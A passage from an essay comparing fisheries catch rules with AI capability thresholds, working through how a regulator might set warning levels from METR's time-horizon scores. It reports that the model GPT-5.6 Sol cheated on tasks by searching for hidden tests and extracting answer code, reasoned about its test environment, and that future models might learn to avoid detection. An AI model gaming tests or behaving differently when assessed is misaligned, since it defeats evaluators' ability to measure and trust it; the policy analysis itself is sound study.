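*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to dangerous advances in AI that would not depend on a trigger and would last until development can continue without catastrophic risks. The central Arctic Ocean treaty also starts with a ban, but no fleet was fishing there commercially. AI companies already have products, customers and investors, so a halt would cost them far more.

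Fisheries managers can also test a rule on simulated stocks before relying on it, as ICCAT did for albacore. No accepted model exists of how dangerous AI abilities develop. Mengesha recommends testing policies against hundreds of plausible futures, which does not require agreement on a forecast. This could expose a badly designed rule, but passing would be weaker evidence that the rule works than it is for albacore, because nobody knows whether the chosen futures include the likely ones.

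### What does a test score measure?

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on how METR treated cheating. In some tasks, the model looked for hidden tests or extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

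| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon, in hours | 95% interval, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Fish assessments can also change a lot when scientists change an assumption, as the mackerel revision showed. Unlike fish, however, an AI model may recognize that it is being assessed. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use, and repeating the test would not remove that error.

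This also makes good results harder to interpret. METR was partly reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

### Where a warning level would lie

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week. The figure is arbitrary. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Each end of the range differs from the estimate by a factor of 2.16. If this is a 95% interval, the error on a logarithmic scale is

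ln(2.16)/1.96 = 0.39

ICES places its buffer above the limit because the danger is a falling stock. For AI the danger is a rising score, so the warning level goes below the threshold. With the same 5% standard and the same error, it is

40 × exp(−1.645 × 0.39) = 21 hours

A model that scores 21 hours has a 5% chance of a true horizon above 40 hours. Setting the warning level at 21 hours would cause some false alarms, because a model with a true horizon of 15 hours would have about a one-in-five chance of scoring above it. If better tests cut the error to 0.2, the warning level could rise to 29 hours.

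The warning also has to come early enough for the developer to build the safeguards. Suppose that takes four months, and the time horizon of new models doubles every four months. The warning level then has to be half as high, about 10.5 hours with the larger error. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, is above that level, so the developer would need to act.

Without the allowance for preparation time, the answer depends on how METR treats cheating. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, the top of the interval is exactly 40 hours, so the chance that the model is past the threshold is about 2.5% and the model passes. If METR discards those attempts, the chance is roughly three in four. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate is far above the threshold.

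A buffer allows for random error in a score, but not for disagreement about what the score should count. The regulator would have to decide how to score cheating before the test, just as ICCAT's albacore procedure fixes the data and the assessment model. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, but it can make a model look weaker than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. A stricter rule would require action if any reasonable method put the risk above 5%. That rule would have required action on Sol, though perhaps unnecessarily.

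### Fixed triggers or judgment?

METR's conclusion about Sol is a good argument for discretion, because a rule based only on the time horizon would have excluded the evidence METR relied on. Sol's time horizon was too uncertain to use, so METR looked at other test results from OpenAI and at the long-term trend. It judged that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

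Fixed rules can also fail by being wrong too often. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a threshold's credibility and lead to pressure to relax it. Some experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* feared that thresholds would turn into box-ticking, and several wanted them to stay flexible as knowledge improves. Fisheries scientists make a similar argument. *Consideration of reference points for the management of renewable resources* discusses reference points alongside adaptive management, in which managers make repeated decisions and use the results to learn how the system works. *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (2016) finds that rules take different forms because stocks and fisheries have different histories and needs. Similarly, a single trigger for every AI company might not suit any of them well.

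People can use discretion to avoid acting when action requires a sacrifice. In 2006, ICCAT's members used theirs to set the bluefin catch limit at about twice the level scientists advised. Discretion has also led to better decisions, including the 2009 cut to the southern bluefin catch limit and Anthropic's training delay, but no rule guaranteed either one.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that combines a fixed trigger with judgment. A model above the computing threshold would have to undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The developer could neither avoid the review nor decide its outcome. This approach would suit AI better than a formula that automatically halts development at a given score, at least while scores vary as much as Sol's.

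ICCAT's albacore rule suggests another way to limit discretion. When a stock is depleted, managers may set the catch below the level allowed for monitoring, but not above it. An AI rule could set the minimum a developer must do at a threshold and leave it free to do more. A developer that thought the alarm was false would have to convince an outside reviewer before doing less.
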